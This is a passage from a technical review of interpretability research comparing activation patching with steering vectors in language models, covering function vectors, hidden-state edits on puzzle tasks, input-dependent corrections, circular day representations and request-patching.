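The share of answers flipped fell more than the margin recovery did. If a pair's two margins are equal and opposite, an edit has to recover more than half of the difference to flip the answer, so an average recovery of 27.5% flips few answers. The same happened in a smaller experiment on GPT-2 small, which patched nine attention heads identified as mainly responsible for the model's performance on the template task. Patching those heads at the adjective and verb along the sentiment direction alone reduced the margin by 54.8% and flipped 58.3% of answers. Patching them along all directions reduced the margin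 by 75% and flipped 97% of answers, a difference of 20 points for the margin and 39 points for the answers.

Language models store a summary of a clause's sentiment at the comma that follows it. Tigges and colleagues removed only the sentiment direction, as learned by DAS, from the commas in treebank reviews, and Pythia-2.8b's margin fell by 18%. Replacing the commas' entire states with an average comma state reduced it by 17%. These results suggest that the commas hold little that this task needs beyond the sentiment direction. Both experiments test necessity, so they don't contradict the patching results.

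### A fixed vector against a patch

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, compared patching with adding a fixed vector. They arranged 16 nouns in either a four-by-four grid or a ring, then generated random walks in which each word was a neighbour of the previous one. Given enough of a walk, Llama-3.1-8B starts to predict neighbours of the current word. Each pair of prompts had a ring walk as the base and a grid walk as the source, both ending on the same word. The margin was the average logit of that word's neighbours in the grid minus the average logit of its neighbours in the ring.

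Across 200 pairs with 1,400 tokens of context, replacing the final token's state moved the ring run an average of 59.8% of the way to the grid run's margin at layer 16, 86.0% at layer 26 and 98.7% at layer 30. The steering vector was the average grid state minus the average ring state, computed from 1,000 walks of each kind and added at the final token of 500 new ring walks. Averaged over layers 20 to 28, steering recovered 8.7% of the gap at strength 1 and 44.9% at strength 5. Random vectors of the same length recovered at most 1.9%, and vectors built after shuffling the grid and ring labels recovered nothing.

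The gap between steering and the patch at layer 26 is about 77 percentage points at strength 1 and 41 at strength 5. These figures are approximate because the steering results cover a range of layers and a different set of pairs. The patch at layer 30 is a poor reference because only one layer separates it from the readout, where 100% is guaranteed. The 59.8% at layer 16 is more informative because half of the network still has to run after the patch.

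Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the state contains both a broad direction for the type of graph and finer information about particular connections or contexts, which one vector cannot capture. The results fit this account. From strength 0.5 to strength 5, the vector recovered between 8.4 and 9.0 points per unit of strength, so its effect grew almost in proportion to strength. A threshold or saturation along the vector therefore cannot explain why it has so little effect at strength 1.

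However, part of the gap may arise because the walks can end on 16 different words, each with its own neighbours. As with the changing answer pairs discussed earlier, a fixed vector would recover only 1/16 of the patch's effect, about 6%, if the gradients were perpendicular. The measured 8.7% is not far above that, though the comparison is rough because neighbouring words overlap and the edits take place before the readout. This part of the gap would remain even if the model represented "this is a grid" in one general way. Using a separate average for each final word would show how much of the gap this accounts for.

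Kowalyshyn and colleagues also tested grid neighbours that had never appeared beside the final word in the ring walk. After a patch at layer 16, these words still scored 2.8 logits below the alternatives on average. They scored 0.5 above them after a patch at layer 26 and 2.0 above at layer 30. The fixed vector was much less effective at raising their scores. Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret the patching result as evidence that the model does more than replay earlier transitions. But the source run's prompt contained a long walk on the grid, which probably included many of the tested transitions, so the patch could have carried over copied information.

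### Directions that work for only one question

The useful part of a state can be even more specific. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from 25 tasks both directly and after reasoning step by step. They copied the state at each reasoning token into the final position of the direct prompt, at a late layer, and recorded whether the model then answered correctly. On average, 17% of the copied states led to a correct answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen.

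For each question, they averaged the states that had worked and subtracted half the average of those that had failed. They then rotated the direct prompt's final state to point in the resulting direction, keeping its length unchanged. Mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen, higher than the 69% and 77% the models reached by reasoning step by step. When they instead used the average of these directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen, no higher than without the intervention, even though they tested the average on the same questions it came from.

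The gap between the specific edit and the shared one is large, but two features of the design exaggerate it. First, a full rotation replaces everything about the state except its length, so rotating to the task average also erased whatever the final state contained about the question. Adding a vector would have left that information in place. Second, Mehrafarin and Konstas chose the states by checking them against the correct answer, so some of the question-specific directions may largely contain that answer, which averaging across questions with different answers would cancel out. Directions that contain the answer can't be the whole explanation, since the model often wrote short intermediate steps when it had to calculate something. But the 85% measures what is possible with knowledge of the right answer, not how much "reasoning" a common direction leaves out.

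### A small edit does as much as full replacement

Sometimes the rest of the state adds nothing. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle with eight configurations. The model reads a list of moves and writes down the configuration after each one. Two bits of the configuration are visible, meaning that they can be worked out by counting the moves, whatever their order. The third, hidden bit depends on the order. Move Q followed by move T gives the same visible bits as T followed by Q, but the opposite hidden bit. They trained models on two versions of the puzzle, based on the quaternion group $Q_8$ and the dihedral group $D_8$, which have the same visible bits but update the hidden one differently.

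They then changed the hidden bit inside the model without changing the text. At the token where the current hidden bit appears, they took the average layer-12 state for the configuration with the opposite bit and subtracted the average for the actual configuration. They added to the state only the part of this difference that lay in a 16-dimensional subspace. If the model uses its internal value, it should predict the next hidden bit that follows from the edited configuration, even though the text still shows the original.

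After the 16-dimensional edit, the model continued from the opposite configuration in 80% of cases in $Q_8$ and 91% in $D_8$. Edits with the same number of dimensions, but in a random subspace or entirely outside the chosen one, succeeded in about 2% of cases. Chance is the wrong baseline because a model that ignores the edit continues from the original configuration, which this test counts as a failure. Replacing the whole state with the average for the opposite configuration did no better than the 16-dimensional edit. A one-dimensional edit was enough in $Q_8$ and a two-dimensional edit in $D_8$, although the full state has 3,584 dimensions.

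The edit is not quite a steering vector, because it depends on which of the eight configurations the puzzle is in, but it depends on nothing else in the prompt. Averaging removes the moves that led to the configuration and all the other details that differ between prompts, and the model seems to work just as well without them.

An edit like this could succeed by pushing the model towards a particular next answer, without changing any internal record of the configuration. Shih and colleagues used two controls to test this. In the *move-swap* control, they kept the edited configuration the same and changed the upcoming move to one that should lead to the opposite hidden bit. The prediction changed with the move, whereas an edit that pushed a fixed answer would have given the same result for both moves. The model predicted the correct result for the supplied move more often than the result for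 the other move, by 57 percentage points in $Q_8$ and 68 in $D_8$.

The *conflicting-continuation* control tests whether a state copied from another prompt brings that prompt's next answer with it. It inserts a state from a real prompt whose next move led to the opposite of the answer now required. The model gave the answer required by the current move in 80% of cases in $Q_8$ and 90% in $D_8$, and otherwise gave the answer from the copied state's original prompt. One real example of the opposite configuration worked as well as the average over many.

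Over a single step, the two controls do not distinguish an edit that rewrites the current hidden bit from one that makes the model reverse the next bit, because in both groups flipping the current bit always flips the next one, whatever the move. The path of the edit's effect through the model favours the first explanation, at least in $Q_8$. There, blocking a single attention link in layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next bit, removed 94% of the effect. In $D_8$ no single link mattered as much, and blocking a set of four removed 69%.

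The main result also held in Mistral-7B, which followed the edited configuration 93% and 94% of the time. It was weaker when Qwen wrote its own intermediate steps instead of reading correct ones. Among runs that were correct up to the edited token, the next bit followed the edit in 66% of cases in $Q_8$, below the 70% success threshold set in advance, and in 90% in $D_8$. The final answer agreed with the edited version in 72% of cases in $Q_8$ and 85% in $D_8$.

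This puzzle suits a small edit about as well as any task could. The fine-tuning taught the model to write one crucial bit at one known token, and to calculate each step from the last. The original model, and a model fine-tuned on the same puzzles but only on their final answers, showed no sign of using the bit in this way. A concept that a model learns from ordinary text has no designated place like this. The scores are also based on answers rather than margins, so full replacement might have shifted the margins further without changing any more answers.

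### A vector does far more than the patch

The clearest case of a reversed gap, in the same paper, involves *function vectors*. Todd and colleagues developed these to capture a task that a model infers from examples in its prompt, such as translating English words into Spanish. The first step is to rank attention heads by how much they matter for the task. The model reads a prompt whose examples have wrong answers, and the experimenter replaces one head's output with its average output from prompts with correct examples. The better this restores the right answer, the higher the head ranks. The function vector is the sum of the top heads' average outputs, expressed as an addition to the residual stream. Nadaf uses the same name for a plain average difference between states, and *Steering off Course* (2025) classes function vectors as a form of activation patching, even though experimenters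 add them to the state.

Shih and colleagues built function vectors for turning present-tense verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and for translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Every prompt contained ten examples and a new word. The source prompt's examples were correct, while the base prompt had the same answers shuffled among the examples, so that "dog" might be paired with the Spanish word for cat. The recoveries below are relative to the reference patch described earlier, which replaces the final token's state from the edited layer onwards and produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts in both models. They made each of the other edits at a single layer, 7 in Qwen and 8 in Llama.

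| Edit at one layer | Length of the edit | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patch | natural | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector | natural | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector | 77 times natural in Qwen, 26 times in Llama | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| The pair's own difference | same as the large function vector | 61.2% | −10.1% |
| Average difference from other prompts | same | 61.3% | 8.5% |
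| Function vector for the other task | same | 66.5% | −2.8% |
| Random vector | same | 17.5% | −31.6% |

The gap is therefore −53 percentage points in Qwen and −84 in Llama, but the reversal depends entirely on the vector's length. At the vector's natural scale, the function vector and the patch are both within 2 points of zero, and the patch does slightly better in Qwen.

The large effect in Qwen needs no special explanation either, since it looks like the result of magnifying a very weak influence. Multiplying the function vector's natural-scale effect of 0.73% by 77 gives 56%, close to the measured 54.4%. That agreement is partly luck, because the natural-scale effect is too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The pair's own difference behaves similarly, with an effect of 1.4% at its natural length and 61% when magnified. In Llama, by contrast, the function vector does about twice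 as well as such scaling would predict, and magnifying the pair's own difference doesn't help at all.

The patch probably has little effect because the edits are at layers 7 and 8, before much of what the model learned from the examples has reached the final token. If the paper lists each head's layer first, as is usual, the heads that supplied Qwen's function vector are in layers 16 to 18, and Llama's single head is in layer 13. The source and base runs therefore probably have similar states at the final token when the patch is applied, so replacing one with the other changes little. The function vector adds, at a much larger magnitude, something that the model would normally write several layers later.

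The choice of strength matters too. *Steering off Course* gives 1 as the typical strength for function vectors, but Shih and colleagues chose 15 for Qwen and 10 for Llama because these values worked well on separate calibration prompts. If the lengths they report include this factor, as their wording suggests, the vectors at strength 1 would still be about 5 times as long as the natural difference for Qwen and 2.6 times for Llama. An ordinary function vector would then be a large edit at these layers, though much smaller than 77 times natural scale.

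The control directions in the lower half of the table test whether the effect depends on the vector's direction or just its length. In Llama, only the right function vector clearly helped, and a random vector of the same length made performance worse. In Qwen, three other vectors did at least as well as the right one, including a vector for translating into Spanish, a task unrelated to forming past tenses. The right vector in Qwen therefore seems to work partly through a mechanism that many large edits can trigger.

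The paper also tested whether a function vector's effect persists after the vector is removed. It added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place any other changes that the layers in between had made. In all 14 cases, across four word tasks, subtraction abolished the task-specific effect unless it came very late. Much of the effect survived only from layers 22 to 24 onwards in Qwen and layers 18 to 25 in Llama, by which point other large vectors also influenced the answer. This suggests that the layers in between do not quickly turn the vector into a lasting representation of the task. It fits the idea that the vector imitates the output of heads in the middle of the network, which later layers normally read. Early subtraction removes the vector before those later layers can use it.

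A final experiment tested whether the vector means something like "give the correct answer". The experiment assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then switched the labels while keeping the task the same. If the vector pushes towards the correct answer, steering should favour the other label after the switch. Without steering, the models followed the assigned labels in 93% of cases in Qwen and 70% in Llama. But the vector's effect did not switch with the labels. The part of the effect that followed the correct answer was slightly negative in both models, at −0.32 and −0.25 on the margin between the labels, while another part always favoured the same label, whatever it stood for.

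Function vectors also failed to reproduce the small edit in the $Q_8$ puzzle. One built for that purpose produced the intended next configuration in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the hidden-bit edit. These fairly close rates don't establish that both edits changed the same bit, because the edits themselves were quite different. The function vector's edit was 2.2 times as long, the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay within the 16-dimensional subspace.

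These results led Shih and colleagues to separate three properties that steering studies often treat as one. An edit has *efficacy* if it changes behaviour, and *specificity* if other edits of the same size don't have the same effect. It shows *state-like use* if later steps apply their normal rule to the edited value, as when the puzzle model applied the next move to the altered configuration. The function vector in Qwen had only efficacy, while the one in Llama also had specificity. Only the hidden-bit edit showed state-like use. State-like use is a stricter standard than showing that a model responds to natural values along a direction, because the edit has to produce the right result for every possible next step. It is also hard to test for most concepts, because nobody knows the exact rule by which a model should update a concept like "positive sentiment" after reading another word.

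The paper is cautious about how far the reversed gap generalises. It studies one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. The models, tasks, layers and strengths all differ between the two settings, so the greater specificity in Llama may be due to something other than the model. The experiments also edited only the final token, so the failure of the patch shows only that the state at that token and layer was not enough to restore the task. A representation of the task may well exist at other tokens or across several of them, or form later.

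### What decides which pattern appears

The effect of either intervention depends heavily on where the experimenter makes the edit. A patch can insert only information that the source run has already moved to that location, whereas a vector can add information from anywhere, including later layers. In the graph experiment, patching the final token became steadily more effective between layers 16 and 30. Function vectors tend to follow the opposite pattern. Nadaf found that they worked best when added between layers 2 and 8, while the correct answer became readable from the model's own state only around layers 28 to 32. If patches of the final token are generally weak in those early layers, as they were in Shih and colleagues' two settings, reversed gaps should be common there. The same task could then show a reversed gap early in the network and an ordinary one later, so a gap measured at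 one layer is not a fixed property of the concept.

Where patching works, how well a simpler edit does seems to depend mainly on how many different changes the prompts require. The puzzle needs only one bit changed, and an average for each configuration works as well as full replacement. Template reviews need much the same shift in sentiment each time, and moving the right amount along one direction recovers about three quarters of the margin. Real reviews vary more, and the same method recovers about a quarter. In the graph task, the right next words depend on the current word, and a fixed vector at strength 1 recovers less than a tenth. The theory predicts this ordering, but the studies differ in their models, measures and edits, so the evidence for it is suggestive at best.

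The choice of strength can then hide or reverse any remaining gap between the patch and the vector. A patch has a fixed size, but experimenters can try many strengths for a vector and report the best. In the graph task, the vector's effect was nearly proportional to its strength up to 5. If that continued, a strength of about 10 would match the patch at layer 26, and higher strengths would exceed it. That would close the average gap, but the vector would still add the same push after each of the 16 words, and would presumably still be poor at raising the particular neighbours each word needs.

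## Experiments that put the context-specific part back in steps

A steering vector leaves out the remainder $r_i$ of a pair difference, and a whole-state patch restores all of it. Several methods fall between the two. Depending on the input, some vary how strongly they push along one fixed direction, and others vary a mixture of directions. If such an edit does nearly as well as full replacement, its extra freedom over a fixed vector is enough to account for the gap between steering and patching. Most of these methods were designed to improve a model with little compute, so their experiments don't always include the controls needed to explain that gap.

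### One direction, with a strength that depends on the input

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, to make the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. Qwen tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. Astra rewrote 0.016% of Qwen's weights, which raised its accuracy on the problem set MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out that this edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on Qwen's current activations.

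Astra derived the direction from eight short texts that it wrote itself: four passages of productive reasoning, and a repetitive version of each. The average looping state minus the average productive state, rescaled to length one, gives the direction $u$. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, works out what the weight change does at each token. A feed-forward step adds a sum of fixed columns $w_j$ to the residual stream, each multiplied by an activation $z_j$ that depends on the input. Astra altered 64 columns in each of two layers, which has the same effect as this edit to the state:

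$$h \leftarrow h - 6\,a\,u, \qquad a = \sum_{j} z_j\,(u \cdot w_j)$$

Here $a$ is the amount those columns would have written along $u$ without the edit. A contribution of $+a$ becomes $-5a$, so the edit opposes looping most strongly where the original columns promoted it most. The choice of direction matters. In Astra's own trials on training problems, subtracting the component along $u$ raised accuracy from about 9% to between 33% and 48%, depending on the multiplier, while a random direction gave 12.5%.

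The edit resembles a directional patch, except that the amount comes from the edited run rather than a source run. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, measured an average $a$ of 0.098 on looping text and 0.063 on finished answers in the first of the two layers, and 0.129 and 0.091 in the second. The amount varied a good deal across positions, with a standard deviation larger than the average in both layers.

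It is less clear whether the variation is needed. Wang and colleagues kept $u$ and trained the "sensing vector" that sets the strength, which improved the results further. Barry chose the amounts by optimising for a strong push on looping tokens and almost none on productive ones. With only 8 columns per layer, this scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit. But a better rule for the amounts may also change their average, and Barry argues that a steering vector has the same effect.

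Syed's own edit shows that adding a constant vector can also break the loops. Syed trained a few of Qwen's weights, chosen by the size of their gradients, and found that many of them multiply activations that hardly change from token to token, so changing such a weight adds nearly the same vector at every token. To check this, Syed trained only the columns attached to four of these activations, then imitated the result by adding three fixed vectors to the original model, one in each of the first three layers. On 96 problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the original model scored 11.5% unmodified, 42.7% with the trained edit and 45.8% with the fixed vectors.

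This doesn't show that Astra's varying strength is unnecessary, because the two edits use different layers and directions and have different effects. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1%, against 45.7% for the best full-strength version of Syed's. At 4,096 tokens it scored only 6.7%, against 39.5%. Adding a half-strength version of Syed's largest edit to Astra's raised the score at the 32,768-token limit to 62.2%, so the two seem to fix partly different problems. To isolate the effect of varying the strength, one would keep Astra's layers and $u$ and replace $a$ with its average.

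Syed's results also show that restoring an edit piece by piece can be misleading, because a part that seems useless by one measure may contribute to an effect that appears only above a threshold. One edit changed 1,398 weights, 888 in the near-constant channels and 510 elsewhere. The model finished about 60 to 65 of 500 answers with either part alone, but about 342 with both. Accuracy, however, rose by 9.5 and 17.3 percentage points with the separate parts, which nearly add up to the full edit's gain of 27.5.

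The opposite design fixes the amount and takes the direction from the input. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, multiplied activations by learned factors:

$$h \leftarrow (1 + c)\,h = h + c\,h$$

Scaling an activation adds a term in the activation's own direction. If a component writes "Tom" on one prompt and "Anne" on another, doubling its output helps with both, which a single vector added at the same place could not do as directly. Stoehr and colleagues tested scaling on two artificial tasks, one about who receives a gift and one in which the prompt contradicts the model's knowledge of capital cities. The scaling factors did about as well as learned vectors at changing the answer without disturbing other words. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, there are 912 factors to learn, compared with 1,459,200 numbers for the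 vectors. Another version computes the factors from the activations, so it also works on prompts of different lengths.

The learned vectors did about as well as scaling, so these tasks give no evidence of a gap that scaling closes. They do suggest that a successful vector may reveal little about direction, because Stoehr and colleagues got different directions each time they refitted the vectors. The places where the vectors changed length most were more stable.

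In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also add a calibration that adapts to each input to an averaged instruction vector, but they use the vector mainly as a reference for locating the weights responsible for instruction following.

### Several directions at once

A more direct test comes from work on replacing the examples in a prompt. Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, ran the same questions and answers with and without a fixed set of worked examples in front of them. At every layer, they recorded how the examples changed the output of attention. They then fitted a formula that predicts this change from the attention activations $z$ in the run without examples:

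$$\hat{D}(z) = z\,\Delta W + \Delta b$$

The matrix $\Delta W$ provides the part that depends on the input, and $\Delta b$ is constant. The best-fitting constant is $\Delta b = v - \bar{z}\,\Delta W$, where $v$ is the average change and $\bar{z}$ the average activation. Substituting it gives

$$\hat{D}(z) = v + (z - \bar{z})\,\Delta W$$

This is the earlier split of a pair difference into an average and a remainder. The first term is an ordinary steering vector applied to attention outputs. The second term predicts the remainder without a source run, and it averages to zero over the fitting data. Woo and colleagues also tested the average change $v$ alone, so comparing results with and without the second term shows how much the predictable part of the remainder adds.

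The full replacement needs no separate experiment. If every question token received the attention outputs from the run with examples at every layer, its state would match its state in that run throughout, so the score would equal that of the model with the examples in its prompt.

These are the accuracies for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on average over 12 benchmarks and on five of them:

| Benchmark | No examples | Fixed vector | Fixed vector plus input-dependent part | Examples in prompt |
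|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 73.5% | 72.8% | 80.7% | 78.6% |
| News topic (AG News) | 58.8% | 58.8% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Question type (TREC) | 62.0% | 68.7% | 83.9% | 79.9% |
| Five-level sentiment (SST-5) | 33.8% | 34.2% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| Truth of a claim (CREAK) | 79.2% | 77.2% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Paraphrase or not (MRPC) | 66.9% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 50.7% |

The fixed vector alone scores slightly worse than no intervention, but adding the input-dependent part produces a correction that scores 2.1 points higher than putting examples in the prompt. Most of that lead comes from the paraphrase task, where the examples lower the score and the correction doesn't. Fitting the correction also used 25 labelled questions per class, which is more labelled data than a few examples in a prompt would provide.

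The model's activations on the bare question were therefore enough to predict the part of the remainder that mattered here, without a source run. The correction is "context-specific" in the sense that the same rule produces different outputs on different prompts.

Woo and colleagues then split the matrix $\Delta W$ into components, each of which pushes in one direction by an amount that depends on the input, and restored them gradually from the largest down. With none restored, only the constant $\Delta b$ remained, and accuracy was 73.0%, almost the same as with the fixed vector $v$. The correction then had a cosine similarity of 0.636 with $v$. With all of them restored, accuracy was 80.7% and the similarity was 0.438. Taken at face value, a cosine of 0.438 means that only about a fifth of the correction's squared length lies along $v$.

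Woo and colleagues also report that $z\,\Delta W$ without the constant scored 80.6%, and conclude that the gains come mainly from input-dependent changes. This result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than the table is, because the activations don't average to zero and $z\,\Delta W$ therefore still contains a constant part, $\bar{z}\,\Delta W$.

A single component can only vary the strength of the push along one direction, which could be enough for a task with two possible answers. A fixed vector pushes every claim towards "true" or every claim towards "false", but a component whose sign varies can push each claim towards the correct answer, as in Example A. Classifying a question as one of six types calls for pushes in several directions. The large gains on topics, question types and five-level sentiment therefore suggest that extra directions contribute, while the gain on true and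 false claims could come from varying strength alone.

The fixed vector's failure on Llama may not carry over to other models. Woo and colleagues compared several existing methods on Gemma-2-27b, where accuracy was 82.2% without examples and 87.9% with them. A method that repeatedly refines its vectors reached 86.3%, one point below the input-dependent correction's 87.3%. On Gemma, better-built fixed vectors can evidently recover most of the benefit of examples.

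### When the states lie on a circle

For some concepts, the average difference is zero however carefully one builds it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, mentions the rings that Engels and colleagues found for the days of the week. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model places the seven days at equal distances on a circle of radius 1, with Monday as day 0:

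$$p_k = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

To change a prompt about one day into a prompt about the next, the state must move by $D_k = p_{k+1} - p_k$. Each of these seven steps has length 0.87, but each points 51.4 degrees away from the one before. Their sum is

$$(p_1 - p_0) + (p_2 - p_1) + \dots + (p_0 - p_6) = 0$$

because every day appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The average vector for "next day" is therefore zero, and no strength can rescue it, although a patch with the next day's state would work on every prompt.

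The steps sum to zero wherever the seven points lie, so the cancellation alone is not evidence of a circle. If the days lay on a straight line, six of the steps would be +1 and the step from Sunday back to Monday would be −6. Leaving out the Sunday pair would then give a vector that works for the other six days. On the circle, leaving out any one pair gives an average of length 0.14 that points opposite to the missing step and is useless for most of the others. Rebuilding the vector without one pair is therefore an easy way to tell a cyclic task from a circular representation.

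A particular day does have a vector. For Tuesday, it is the average difference between Tuesday's state and the states of the six other days, which equals $\tfrac{7}{6}$ times Tuesday's own state. If the model picks the day closest in angle, adding this vector to Friday's state gives Wednesday, and adding twice this vector to any day's state gives Tuesday. A researcher could therefore find that "Tuesday" steers well and "one day later" doesn't steer at all, in the same two dimensions of the same model.

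The step to the next day is nevertheless simple to compute from the current state. If $R$ is the matrix that rotates the plane by 51.4 degrees, then

$$D_k = (R - I)\,p_k$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is a linear function of the state with two components, so a correction like Woo and colleagues' could learn it exactly. A two-component correction that closes the gap is thus compatible with two separate concepts of varying strength and with one circular concept.

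Intermediate edits can help separate these cases. For two days that are three days apart, the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre of the circle, where no day stands out, while the midpoint of the arc is still at distance 1. If the model shows a clear preference for the days in between only after the edit along the arc, the curve matters to later layers. If it also shows clear preferences all along the straight line, the circle may be only a convenient description of seven points.

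Methods for steering with curved boundaries use the same algebra. *WAQS* (2026) replaces the usual linear probe with a quadratic one, whose score contains products of entries in the state:

$$s(h) = h^\top A h + b \cdot h, \qquad \nabla s(h) = 2Ah + b$$

with a symmetric matrix $A$. A linear probe recommends pushing along the same vector $b$ everywhere. The quadratic probe adds $2Ah$, which changes with the state, yet the resulting edit is still a matrix multiplication plus a constant, so one can merge it into the model's weights. A fixed vector may fall short of it because the boundary between two concepts bends, even if the concepts themselves don't form a ring.

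Later layers can also respond in a highly nonlinear way when steering vectors are scaled or added together. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that produces four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer for their own task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third one. Neither result should be possible if a vector's direction simply stood for a concept and its length for the concept's intensity. Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so they show that language models can respond this way, but not how often a model's own concepts behave like this. They still make it risky to assume that a vector that works well at one strength means the same thing at another.

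### A whole state can carry something general

So far the information missing from the vector has varied with the input. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, found a clear exception, in which some of what a whole-state patch adds is not specific to the particular pair.

One experiment used prompts that contain some material and a request to retrieve something from it. For example, one prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, while another tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character. The final token's state was copied from the run on the first prompt into the run on the second, one layer at a time. In Pythia-2.8b, copying it before layer 13 had no effect, and the model answered "Bob". After layer 27, the model mostly gave the first prompt's answer, "Valencia". At layers 15 and 16, it answered "Paris", because the copied state carried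 the request for a city and the model then retrieved the answer from the second story.

Variengien and Winsor call this *request-patching*. They tested 15 tasks and 18 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B, and kept the 106 task-model combinations in which the model was more than 70% accurate before patching. They chose the two prompts at random from the same task. In 98 combinations, the patched model gave the answer to the transferred question at least 70% of the probability it normally gives a correct answer. The main exception was a simple pattern-copying task in large models. Patching also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the state can't just hold traces of the prompt's layout.

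The usual recovery measure would be misleading for these patches. It compares the source answer with the base answer, here "Valencia" with "Bob", but the patched model outputs neither. An experimenter who looked only at that comparison could conclude that the patch had failed or only partly worked, when it had completely changed which question the model answered. Pairs with the same story and different questions would avoid the problem, because the answer to the transferred question would then be the same as the source answer.

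Variengien and Winsor used a state from a single trusted prompt to protect question answering against text that distracts the model from its task. Accuracy rose from 0% to 70.5% in Pythia-410m and from 15.5% to 97.5% in Pythia-12b. The inserted state was general enough to work on prompts other than the one it came from.

This bears on what the remainder means. Suppose one inserts the same state $h_0$ into every base run. The change to run $i$, its average and the remainder are

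$$D_i = h_0 - h_{b,i}, \qquad v = h_0 - \bar{h}_b, \qquad r_i = \bar{h}_b - h_{b,i}$$

where $\bar{h}_b$ is the average base state. The remainder contains nothing from the source prompt. All it does is remove whatever distinguishes this base state from the average one, such as a distraction or an old question. Adding $v$ would put the new question on top of the old one without erasing it. A gap between the patch and the vector could therefore arise because the vector fails to *remove* something, even if the concept it adds is the same everywhere. Variengien and Winsor's experiments don't include the corresponding steering vector, so they leave open how large that gap would be.

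Even a general state may have different effects in different contexts. In the same Pythia model, Variengien and Winsor found attention heads that help retrieve the city only if it has a specific name, such as Cusco. In all of these prompts, the request passes through the same token and layer, but later components act on it differently. In the covariance formula, this means that the gradients vary even though the concept arrives in a common form.

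### Patching from a mismatched pair

A useful control for all these designs is to take the source state from a different pair that shares the concept. For the film reviews, this means replacing the state in "I thought this movie was terrible" with the state from another positive review that has a different adjective and wording. This mismatched patch overwrites the base state just as the matched patch does, but only the matched patch supplies this review's details. Every pair should use the same answer words, so that a mismatched patch doesn't insert the wrong word.

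Some hypothetical recoveries show how one might interpret the result:

| Matched patch | Mismatched patch | Fixed vector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 50% | The state carries the concept in a general form, but adding one vector doesn't reproduce it. |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | The patch's advantage depends on details that match this context. |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | The new state brings in conflicting details or erases ones that the base run needs. |

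In the first case, the gap could come from curvature, a poorly built vector, or old information that the vector fails to remove. In the third, the re-pairing control described earlier is a useful complement because it adds only the other pair's *difference* and leaves the base run's own details in place. The two controls can disagree. For example, adding the difference between Monday and Tuesday would fail to turn Friday into Saturday on the circle, but using Saturday's state from any other prompt might work well.

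Request-patching comes close to this control because Variengien and Winsor paired prompts at random, and the stories usually differed. Their high scores rule out the third row for most of their tasks. However, they paired all their prompts this way, so they had no matched patch or fixed vector to compare with. In the puzzle experiments described earlier, a state from one real prompt with the desired configuration worked about as well as the average over many, but a small shared edit had already left almost no gap to explain.

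The graph walks would be a good place to run the full comparison, because the fixed vector recovered so little there. Each ring walk could receive a final-token state from three kinds of grid walk: its matched partner, a different walk that ends on the same word, and a walk that ends on another word. If recovery drops only when the final word changes, the part the fixed vector misses depends on the current word, and 16 vectors, one for each word, should recover most of it. If recovery is also much lower with a different walk that ends on the same word, the state must contain information about the walk's particular history, which those 16 vectors would miss.

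## Evidence from adding vectors: what it shows and where it misleads

Most claims that a direction carries a concept rest on steering alone, with no patch at the same place for comparison. Steering is useful as a test because the experimenter can build a vector from one set of prompts and test a prediction about how it will change behaviour on others. The test prompts also don't need matched partners, which helps with behaviours such as asking a clarifying question, where there is often no obvious way to edit a prompt to bring out the behaviour and change nothing else. The experimenter can also remove the direction afterwards to see whether the behaviour depends on it.

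### Adding and removing the same direction

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, did both for clarifying questions. Llama-3.3-70B received 100 requests that conflict mildly with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. It answered 58 of them and asked for clarification on the other 42. Jalal-Kamali took half of the requests, averaged the layer-40 states at the last prompt token for each kind of response, and rescaled the difference to length one. Adding this vector while the model responded to the other 50 requests changed how often it asked for clarification:

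| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The rate rises at every step, and the text stays fluent even at the extremes. But the model already asked for clarification 40% of the time, so the vector changed the rate of an existing behaviour rather than creating a new one. The strongest edits are also large, since the median state at this layer has a length of 12.1 and a strength of 12 adds a vector about as long. The rates at −3 and 3 are therefore better evidence of how the model responds near its ordinary states.

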